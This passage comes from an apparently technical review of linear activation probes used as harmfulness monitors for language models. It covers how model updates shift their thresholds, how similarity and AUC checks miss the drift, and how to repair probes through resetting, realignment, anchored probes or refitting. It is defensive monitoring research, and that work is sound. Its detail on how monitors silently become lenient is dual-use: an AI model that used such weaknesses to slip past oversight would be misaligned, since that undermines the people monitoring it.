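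This is the more dangerous failure because it doesn't look like a fault. The monitor misses more than twice as many harmful prompts, but it also raises fewer alarms, which its operators could take to mean that fewer harmful prompts are arriving. This is only one case among 18, so it can't be used to estimate how often updates have this effect.

The two Mistral instruct versions used the same prompt format, so a format change can't explain the threshold drift. The release also changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back its attention could reach. The corresponding base models had both changes too, but their false-positive ratio at the selected layer was 1.01. This is some evidence that the configuration changes didn't cause the drift, though the base-model test used raw text and the other dataset.

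### Similarity scores miss the shift

A deployer who skips the labelled prompts and checks only how similar the two models' activations are can miss threshold drift. Shire and Kim compared the Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 base models with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1. The lowest value at any layer was 0.993. Yet from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, false positives rose 3.2-fold and detection rose from 42% to 57%.

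The formula explains how this is possible. Put the old model's activations for a set of prompts in the rows of a matrix *X* and the new model's in the rows of *Y*, then subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is

‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Because the first step removes the means, adding the same vector to every new activation cannot change the result at all, however many benign prompts it carries over the threshold. Rotating the new activations doesn't change the result either, although it can ruin a frozen probe. CKA also gives most weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, and the probe's direction may not be one of them.

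In the tests that began from a base model, CKA was at least 0.855 at every layer. For the Mistral base-to-instruct update, which had a 17-fold increase, the lowest value was 0.918. Many researchers would call all of these values high.

The size of an AUC loss is also a weak predictor of threshold damage. Across the nine tests in which the old model was a base model, each measured at many layers, the rank correlation between AUC loss and threshold damage was 0.37, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.67.

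### A change in spread as well as a shift

Shire and Kim compared the two-moment model from the theory section, which adjusts the mean and spread of the benign scores, with a simpler model that adjusts only the mean. The table shows how often each model's prediction came within a factor of 1.5 of the observed change in the false-positive rate. Each case is one update at one layer, and in the first group it is also limited to one dataset.

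| Cases | Number | Mean and spread | Mean only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates from instruct models and later training stages, all cases | 63 | 90% | 73% |
| The same, only where the rate moved | 22 | 77% | 41% |
| Updates from base models, only where the rate moved | 120 | 86% | 27% |

The second and third rows are the harder tests because they cover larger changes, where a model can't do well just by predicting little change. They show that a uniform shift, the usual illustration of threshold drift, explains only a minority of the real cases. The spread of the benign scores also changes, and a moderate change in spread has a large effect at a 1% threshold.

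The new models showed no sign of having lost the information the probes detect. Across 16 comparisons, including released updates and LoRA runs, probes refit on the new models had a median AUC 0.002 higher than the original probes had on the old model. Most of the damage therefore came from scores shifting relative to the threshold.

Benign prompts alone can therefore reveal the drift. Across 156 combinations of test and layer, the theory section's check on stored benign prompts flagged 92% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and left 90% of the others unflagged. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold did about as well, at 94% and 89%. A rule built from Duan's AUC criteria flagged 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, even though it needs labelled harmful prompts. A general statistical test for any change in the benign scores flagged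 97% of them, but it also flagged nearly half of the others.

### What the team predicted in advance

Before Shire and Kim had any evaluation scores for the second half of the table, they fixed which updates it would contain and made three predictions about the two-moment model, all of which held. They predicted that its estimates would grow in proportion to the real changes, that at least 80% would fall within a factor of 1.5, and that the model would beat the mean-only model. They recorded their predictions as dated entries in their own code repository, not in a public registry.

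They did not predict how many rates would double or halve. They chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores, and sorted the 18 tests after all the scores were in. This matters less because readers can apply other cut-offs to the ratios. With a cut-off of 3, six of the ten increases would remain.

The registry is more credible because it also reports failed predictions. Of 107 predictions, 69 held and 24 failed outright, and at least 16 of those failures came from predicting a larger effect than the data showed.

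### Why the two halves of the table are hard to compare

False positives at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, compared with two of the last nine. Several differences between the two groups could contribute to this contrast, so it doesn't establish that thresholds hold up better after updates to instruct models than after updates to base models. The first nine tests fed raw text to both models, while the instruct models in the last nine received text in their chat templates. Most of the first nine used Aegis, and all of the last nine used WildGuardMix. The first group of updates was also chosen without a written rule, so those updates could have been unusually damaging.

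*The Base Case*, an anonymous submission made public in October 2026, offers some independent support for the tempting conclusion. According to Shire and Kim, the paper fitted safety probes to versions of OLMo-3 7B and Apertus 8B from before and after post-training, then applied each probe unchanged to the other versions of the same model. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, it found that rankings held while the thresholds drifted. The thresholds moved less after updates to models that had already been post-trained than after updates to base models.

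The OLMo-2 series fits this finding, although its first step, which produced a large change, also changed the prompt format. Mistral's instruct update is an exception, since it produced one of the largest changes in the table even though both versions were finished instruct models. Starting from an instruct model may make a large change less likely, but a developer still has to measure the change.

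### Benign prompts that sound harmful

An average over benign prompts can also hide a larger change on the prompts most likely to be wrongly flagged. After the update from Phi-3 to Phi-3.5 mini, the frozen probe's false-positive rate on WildGuardMix rose by a factor of only 1.2, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe XSTest prompts that contain alarming words. From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the factors were 1.0 and 2.4, although the default system text also changed in that update. The increase was larger for the Mistral base-to-instruct update, where the share of safe XSTest prompts flagged at layer 16 rose from 5% to 48%.

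Tsatsos found similar behaviour at the default threshold of zero. The base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign requests that sound harmful. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% when applied unchanged to the distilled models, although their AUC on OR-Bench fell by no more than 0.015. A user who checked only the AUC would consider the transfer a success, and might then block most of these benign requests on one of the models.

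The probes rarely flagged ordinary requests. On the base models, they flagged 0% to 3% of Alpaca instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". How serious the drift is therefore depends on who uses the system. It might be barely noticeable in a general chatbot but could make a service for nurses or security researchers unusable.

A threshold can fail even when the model hasn't been updated. Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On the same base models, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which tended to score lower. An auditor who sees the flag rate change after an update should check whether the prompts changed too.

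### Threshold drift and miscalibrated probabilities

Researchers use the word "calibrated" for two different properties, and a probe can have either without the other. A threshold is calibrated if the probe flags the intended share of benign prompts. A probe's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often prompts are harmful, so that about 70% of the prompts it gives a 70% chance of being harmful are harmful.

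A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts can give accurate probabilities on that mixture but badly wrong ones on real traffic. In the training mixture, a prompt with a score of zero is equally likely to be harmful or benign. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful, Bayes' rule lowers the odds for that prompt from 1:1 to 1:99, so the true probability is 1%, not 50%. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate still works, because that rate is measured only on benign prompts and doesn't depend on how common harmful ones are.

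Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can also miss threshold drift. It sorts prompts into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual share of harmful prompts, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of prompts in each bin. Suppose nearly all traffic is benign, the threshold is 0.8, and an update raises the prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 for 2% of prompts, all benign. A false-positive rate of 1% would triple, but the calibration error could change by at most 0.03.

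Tsatsos set his threshold at a probability of one half, so his flag rates reflect both problems. The two can also share a cause. Shire and Kim describe another anonymous submission, on probes that predict the errors of vision-language models, in which post-training mostly shifted the scores by a constant. This shift preserved the rankings but made the probabilities inaccurate.

### The disagreement with Duan over AUC

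These stable AUCs contrast with Duan's results, in which LoRA lowered the probes' AUC by a median of 0.037 and by at least 0.05 in 43% of the cells. None of the 18 tests in the table showed a drop close to that size.

The gap between the two teams' results narrows when only LoRA runs are compared, but a fourfold difference remains unexplained. In Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs, the median loss was about 0.009 and the largest was 0.047. With the same probe recipe, the median loss across released updates was essentially zero, so the kind of update evidently matters.

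| Feature | Duan | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts per probe | At most 595 | 3,200 |
| Layer | Six fixed layers, all counted | The best layer on the old model |
| Activations | Last template token | Average over the prompt |
| Regularisation | Not reported | Strong, chosen on held-out prompts |
| Property | Harmfulness, high stakes, personal data, refusal | Harmfulness |
| Model before LoRA | Instruct models of 2 and 7 billion parameters | A 7-billion-parameter base model |
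| LoRA training data | General, safety and personal data | General and safety |

**Layer choice** alone cannot explain the difference between failure rates of about 1% and 43%. It seemed a likely cause because averaging over six layers includes poor ones, so Shire and Kim tested their probes at every second layer. AUC was lower at layers further from the selected one, by as much as 0.106, but only 2 of the 156 combinations of released update and layer met either of Duan's criteria for failure.

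There is better evidence that the reading position matters. Across the nine later updates, the same team's probes lost about 0.009 AUC on average when reading the last template token, compared with 0.001 when reading the average over the message. Laubrock also found much larger losses at the last token in transfer tests. Even so, none of the nine updates lost as much as 0.05 AUC, and nobody has repeated the team's comparison on the LoRA runs.

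Training size and regularisation probably act together. Both teams had fewer training prompts than activation dimensions, so many directions could separate the training set perfectly, and the regularisation determines which one the regression finds. With weak regularisation, the probe can put large weights on directions along which activations hardly vary, so a small shift along them would change its scores a lot. Shire and Kim found some evidence for this: their worst loss at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157 when they used the weaker default setting of a standard software library. They did not vary the number of training prompts.

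Still, a small training set and weak regularisation do not always cause large losses. Tsatsos used that default setting with at most 400 training prompts, and his probes' average AUC on XSTest fell by no more than 0.019 on any successor. The probes averaged over eight tokens and read layers that had worked well on the base model, which may have limited the loss.

The results disagree partly because the two teams probed different sets of properties. Personal-data probes produced 360 of Duan's 768 large drops, and Shire and Kim had no such probe. But both teams trained harmfulness probes on WildGuardMix, and Duan's harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 in half or more of the fine-tuned cells.

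Model size is another possible cause of the losses. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses in Qwen2.5-3B than in the 7B version in all four of their comparisons, and one of Duan's two models is even smaller than 3B. Because Bakker and Louizos also saw substantial losses after fine-tuning, Duan's are unlikely to be a fluke. Their study cannot isolate the cause, however, because they deliberately followed Duan's design.

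Two other explanations look weak. One is noise, since Duan's test sets had at most 300 prompts and individual AUCs are therefore noisy, but the quantised models used the same test sets and rarely showed a large drop. The other is that Duan started from an instruct model, but judging by *The Base Case*, that should have helped the probes, if anything.

The most likely explanation is the combined effect of several differences: a fragile reading position, small training sets with possibly weak regularisation, a sensitive property and a smaller model. To test this, researchers could run both probe recipes on both teams' adapters, then change one feature at a time.

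The disagreement is only about ranking. Duan reported detection at a 1% false-positive rate, but that measure uses a new threshold for each model, so it doesn't show what happens at the old one. His probes still ranked prompts well on quantised models, but he did not measure how many benign prompts crossed the old threshold. Shire and Kim did not test quantisation, but they cite an anonymous submission on pruning, another form of compression, which sets two of every four weights to zero. After pruning, a frozen harmfulness probe flagged a smaller share of prompts at a fixed threshold.

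## Repairing an old probe without retraining it from scratch

When an update shifts a probe's scores but keeps their order, changing the threshold is enough to restore the false-positive rate. When the update rotates the difference between the classes away from the probe's direction, the developer has to change the probe's inputs or weights. The table lists the main repairs, roughly from least to most effort.

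| Repair | What changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | The threshold | Stored benign prompts |
| Re-estimate the input statistics | The mean and spread of each activation | Prompts with the same mix of classes as the training set |
| Realign the activations | A map placed in front of the probe | The same unlabelled prompts, run through both models |
| Define the probe by examples | The form of the probe, usually before the update | A set of reference examples |
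| Refit on a few labels | Some or all weights | A small labelled set |
| Retrain in full | Everything | A full labelled training set |

### Re-setting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the developer runs the stored benign prompts through the new model, scores them with the frozen probe, and chooses a threshold that at most 1% of them reach. This takes one pass over perhaps 1,000 prompts and requires no new labels. The developer must have kept the prompts themselves, because their scores from the old model can't be used to set the new threshold.

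Shire and Kim tested this in their nine comparisons that started from base models. The average false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times its target with the stored prompts and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh benign prompts. These figures average over many random splits. A single re-set on 1,000 prompts is noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points, so with a 1% target, the rate would typically fall between 0.7% and 1.3%.

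Re-setting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral-7B base-to-instruct update, the frozen probe detected 79% of harmful Aegis prompts, but at a threshold that also flagged 15% of benign ones. The new threshold lowered detection to 35%, below the 40% measured before the update. In the tests on other models, detection after the re-set was close to its old level or higher.

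The repair should also work when a monitor has become too lenient. Detection fell from 74% to 37% when Mistral updated its instruct model from version 0.1 to 0.2. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, lowering the threshold until the monitor again flags 1% of benign prompts would raise detection to about 72%.

The stored prompts have to resemble the benign prompts that the monitor will receive. *The Base Case* reportedly found that resetting the threshold restored the rate only when the prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. Because the repair depends on these stored prompts, the developer also has to protect them from tampering.

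Using recent unlabelled traffic instead is riskier. If the old threshold flagged the top 14 of 1,000 prompts, ten benign and four harmful, the developer could set the new threshold to flag the top 14 again. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, this gave 0.98 to 1.09 times the target rate. But if the harmful share rises, harmful prompts fill more of the 14 places and push the threshold up, so the monitor misses a larger share of them. In Shire and Kim's tests, detection was 20% to 32% when the harmful share had risen to 5%, and 4% to 7% when it had risen to 25%.

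### Re-estimating the input means and spreads

A frozen probe standardises each activation with its mean and standard deviation on the old model. Restandardisation replaces these with values from the new model and keeps the weights, offset and threshold:

*s* = *w* · (*x*′ − *m*′)/*σ*′ + *b*,

where *m*′ and *σ*′ hold the new means and standard deviations, and the division is separate for each coordinate. This removes a shift or stretch of individual activations, but it can't undo a rotation that mixes them.

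Shire and Kim got false-positive rates of 1.01 to 1.71 times the target when they estimated the new statistics on the probe's original training prompts, half of which were harmful. Updating only the means gave about three quarters of the improvement. They also cite an anonymous submission on compressed models that re-centred a frozen probe's inputs the same way and recovered most of the detection lost at the old threshold.

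However, restandardisation overcorrects when traffic is mostly benign. On 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful, the false-positive rate was about 5 to 10 times its target for the Aegis probes and 22 to 24 times for the WildGuardMix probes. Using only benign prompts caused the same problem. In eight of the nine tests, the result was worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

Most of this comes from the mix of classes. Half the training prompts were harmful, so the original mean lay halfway between the classes. The mean of mostly benign traffic is almost the same as the benign mean, so subtracting it instead of the original mean raises every score by nearly half the distance between the classes. The Aegis probes had an AUC of about 0.92, which implies that the classes were about two standard deviations apart. The scores therefore rise by about one standard deviation, which turns a 1% false-positive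 rate into about 9%. For the WildGuardMix probes, with an AUC of about 0.97, the same calculation gives 16%. The measured overshoot was larger, perhaps because benign prompts vary less than a mixture of classes, so dividing by their smaller standard deviations also stretches the scores.

A developer with only benign prompts could avoid this error by running them through the original and fine-tuned models, then subtracting the *change* in their mean activation from the fine-tuned model's activations. This would keep the original midpoint between the classes in place.

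### Fitting a map back to the old activations

Realignment estimates where the old model would have put each new activation. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, places the old activations in the rows of a matrix *X* and the new ones in the rows of *X*′, and subtracts each model's mean, *μ* or *μ*′. A ridge map is

*A* = (*X*′ᵀ*X*′ + *λI*)⁻¹*X*′ᵀ*X*.

It minimises the squared distance between *X*′*A* and *X* plus a penalty, of strength *λ*, on large entries in *A*. An orthogonal Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections. To find it, the developer computes the singular value decomposition *X*′ᵀ*X* = *USV*ᵀ and sets

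*Q* = *UV*ᵀ.

The frozen probe then scores *μ* + *A*ᵀ(*x*′ − *μ*′), or the same expression with *Q* in place of *A*.

Both maps are affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift), so combining either one with the frozen probe gives a new linear probe on the new model. Lee and Kondor prove that the only families of simple probes for which this works are linear probes and polynomials of higher degree. They also cite evidence that affine maps can transfer probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same model family.

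Duan tested realignment on 216 cells across four monitors and three fine-tuning updates, using separate prompts to fit the maps. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. No repair was needed in 105 cells. Realignment fixed the other 111: 51 for personal data, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal.

This criterion is lenient, since a probe whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as repaired at 0.90. But the two monitors that needed the most repairs recovered almost completely. The personal-data probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the old model, and the harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on the real correspondence between old and new activations.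 The recovery figures may be slightly optimistic because they are for the best label-free result under each update. Duan also does not say how the maps were fitted.

Shire and Kim's results are much less favourable. They fitted ridge and Procrustes maps on the stored benign prompts for 18 comparisons of released models and nine LoRA runs. None of the realigned probes was stale by Duan's AUC criteria, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map. Those 13 were six of the nine comparisons that started from base models, four of the other nine comparisons, and three of the LoRA runs.

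### Why realignment can restore AUC but not the false-positive rate

Both results can be true because Duan judged the repairs by ranking, while Shire and Kim judged them by error rates. Duan's probes had also lost enough ranking accuracy to need repair, whereas none of Shire and Kim's frozen probes was stale. Shire and Kim's tests therefore show that realignment did little harm to ranking, but not whether it can restore ranking accuracy that a probe has lost.

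A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate also requires a more exact map than AUC does. Centring approximately corrects the average benign score, but the spread must match too. For normally distributed scores, the spread must be between about 94% and 107% of its old value to keep the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5. If the map shrinks all scores around the benign mean to 80% of their old spread, the rate falls to 0.18%, although the AUC stays the same.

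A ridge map can easily cause such shrinkage when it is fitted on only 1,000 prompts in several thousand dimensions. It zeroes out any part of an activation that lies outside the span of the fitting prompts' activations, and activations from new prompts nearly always have such a part. A Procrustes map preserves lengths, which may be why it did better in all three groups. But this may not be the whole explanation, because Shire and Kim predicted how much each map would change the spread, and their prediction failed.

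A developer can realign a probe to recover its ranking and then reset its threshold. The new threshold should be set using benign prompts that were not used to fit the map. The map has already adapted to the fitting prompts, so their scores will be closer to the old scores than those of new prompts will.

Realignment also doesn't always restore ranking completely. Shire and Kim report that, in the anonymous study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3 training stages, label-free alignment often closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refit one, but sometimes fell short of the refit probe or did worse than the frozen one. Another submission they cite proves that no correction computed only from unlabelled scores can give accurate probabilities after every possible update.

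### Defining a probe by examples

Bakker and Louizos replace the activations with angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. If *h*(*x*) is the activation for input *x*, its new coordinates are

*r*(*x*) = [angle(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*₁)), …, angle(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*ₖ))],

with one angle for each of the *k* anchors. A linear probe then learns from these *k* numbers. A local anchored probe uses one layer, while a global one joins the activations from several layers into a single long vector before computing the angles. The developer has to fit such a probe before the update, so this is more a way to prevent damage than to repair it.

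The table gives the change in the probes' AUC on XSTest after LoRA training on refusals. The values for standard and local probes are averages over six layers, and the global probes combine the same six. The last column shows the results when the anchors' activations are recomputed with the updated model.

| Model | Training examples | Standard | Local anchored | Global anchored | Global, anchors recomputed |
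|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | −0.097 | −0.068 | −0.033 | −0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 512 | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.036 | −0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | −0.081 | −0.130 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 512 | −0.051 | −0.065 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

Global anchored probes lost much less AUC than standard ones in every case, and also after QLoRA. Their initial AUCs were at least 0.993, so this protection did not reduce initial accuracy.

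It is less clear that the anchors provide this protection. In theory, they help because rotating the whole activation space preserves the angles between the anchors and other activations. This requires using the anchors' activations from the fine-tuned model, but the best results mostly came from keeping the old ones. Local anchored probes also did worse than standard ones on the 7B model. Combining six layers may therefore matter more than using angles. Testing an ordinary linear probe on the same six layers, concatenated, would help separate the two effects.

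The results also depend on the seemingly minor choice between using each angle and using its cosine. When Bakker and Louizos used the cosine, the global probes' losses on the 3B model after LoRA roughly doubled, to 0.063 and 0.069. The update tests measured only AUC, so a developer would still need to check the threshold.

Anchors are also useful when the new model has a different width or was trained separately, because the number of coordinates depends only on the number of anchors. But the probes can still transfer poorly. Global anchored probes for correct maths answers scored 0.52 to 0.53 when moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.79.

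Leask and Al Moubayed start from an ordinary linear probe and approximate its direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations:

*w* ≈ *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *c*₁₀*x*₁₀.

A developer could then run the same ten inputs through an updated model and rebuild the direction with the same weights. If the update acts as *x*′ = *Mx* + *c* and the weights sum to zero, the constant cancels and the rebuilt direction is *Mw*, where *w* is the original direction. When *M* is a rotation, a dot product with the rebuilt direction gives the old scores plus a constant. When *M* also stretches the space, the developer has to correct for the stretching, for example with the covariance of the activations.

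Leask and Al Moubayed describe their probes as unaffected by affine transformations. They also find that these transformations are sometimes part of the reason a base-model probe works poorly on a fine-tuned model. This fits Duan's success with realignment, but it doesn't mean that every failure has such a simple cause.

### Refitting with few labels or many

Duan lists three repairs that take more work than realignment: recalibrating the scores, fitting a new classifier on a few labels, and retraining in full. No cell in the repair grid needed any of them by Duan's criterion, so the grid doesn't show how many labels a refit requires.

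With few labels, a developer should avoid fitting all the weights freely, because many different directions would classify the training prompts perfectly. One remedy is to start from the old weights *w* and minimise

classification error + *λ*‖*w*′ − *w*‖².

A large *λ* keeps the new weights *w*′ close to the frozen probe, while a small one gives an ordinary refit. The developer can choose *λ* on held-out labelled prompts, but with so few labels, the choice will also be noisy.

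Full retraining often takes less work than you might expect from its place at the bottom of the table. If the labels describe the prompt, a developer who kept them only has to run the training prompts through the new model and fit a small classifier. Realignment also requires running prompts through the new model, and it needs the old model's activations too, either saved or recomputed. So for properties of the prompt, retraining is usually the better choice when setting a new threshold isn't enough.

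Realignment is more attractive than a refit when the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as deception, because collecting them again is expensive. A refit also makes it harder to compare scores across versions. After realigning the probe, the developer should still label a few of the new model's answers to check the result. Both methods require a new threshold.

### Finding the probes that need repair

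Duan tried to predict the change in AUC before testing the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's performance on the old model, and geometric measures such as the distance between the class means. Duan compared these predictors with simple averages from past cells, such as the average loss for the same monitor and layer. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes when the test cells came from a group absent from training.

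| Group left out of training | Best simple average | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The predictors did better in all four tests, but only slightly for an unseen model, the case that matters most to someone using a model other than Duan's two. The results for unseen updates and families may also overstate the predictors' accuracy. When a LoRA adapter was left out, its merged copy usually stayed in the training data, and the two damaged probes almost identically. A predictor given the adapter's purpose could therefore learn the answer from the merged copy.

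Duan suggests using the predictions to decide which cells to check first. Checking 30% of the cells in the predicted order found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. In practice, this saves less work than the figure implies, because running a prompt through the new model once produces the activations for every layer, and a developer can then check all the layers with almost no extra computation.

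Shire and Kim's check works after the update and looks for threshold drift, which Duan's predictor doesn't cover. It fits a normal distribution to the stored benign scores from each model and computes

*G* = [1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₀)/*σ*₀)].

In the theory section's example, where the benign mean rises by 0.5 and the spread grows by 20%, *G* is 6.4, above the alarm level of 2. The check flagged 92% of the damaged combinations of update and layer, while a rule based on AUC flagged 2%.

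Counting the stored prompts above the threshold did about as well as *G*, but the count depends on only about ten of 1,000 prompts, while *G* uses all of them. With 200 stored prompts, *G* was better than the count at ranking damaged cases above undamaged ones.

The average rate is high, but *G* did worse on some updates. For the Qwen2.5 base-to-instruct update, it missed about two thirds of the few damaged layers. For the update from the Llama-3 to the Llama-3.1 base model, it wrongly flagged two of the three undamaged layers. It did better on the nine LoRA runs, where it flagged 96% of the damaged layers and only 1% of the others.

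### A procedure for one update

The Mistral-7B base-to-instruct update, with an Aegis probe and a 1% threshold, shows how a developer could combine these methods.

1. Before the update, save the labelled training prompts, 1,000 benign prompts for the threshold, and separate benign and harmful test prompts. Record the layer, token positions and prompt format, and save the old activations in case realignment is necessary. Stored prompts can become unrepresentative if users start asking for different things.

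2. Run the 1,000 benign prompts through the new model in the format it will use in deployment. About 151 should reach the old threshold, up from ten, so the threshold needs attention. An unchanged count would not rule out a fall in detection or a problem with one type of benign prompt. Shire and Kim used raw text for both models, so the count could differ with a chat template.

3. Score the labelled test prompts. The AUC has fallen only from 0.917 to 0.911, while detection has risen from 40% to 79% along with the false alarms. Small or outdated sets of harmful prompts can miss failures on particular kinds of misuse, so the developer should also examine each important category separately.

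4. Re-set the threshold. The false-positive rate returns to about 1%, and detection falls to 35%. A developer who looked only at false positives would miss that detection is now below its original 40%.

5. Decide whether 35% is acceptable. If not, refit the probe on the saved labelled prompts, or realign it if the labels are no longer valid. The AUC has barely fallen, so a refit may gain little, and a better kind of probe or more training data may help more. A refit probe can also learn new shortcuts from the wording of the prompts.

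6. Set a threshold for the repaired probe on benign prompts that played no part in the repair, then measure both error rates on the separate test prompts. Include safe requests with alarming wording, because the frozen probe flagged many more of these after the update. An average rate of 1% can still leave a much higher rate on such requests.

7. After deployment, label a sample of both flagged and unflagged traffic. The overall flag rate can't distinguish a drifting threshold from a change in how many prompts are harmful, and a sample of only the flagged prompts would contain none of the harmful ones the probe missed. Even a random sample will include few of these if misuse is rare, so a serious loss of detection could take a long time to find.
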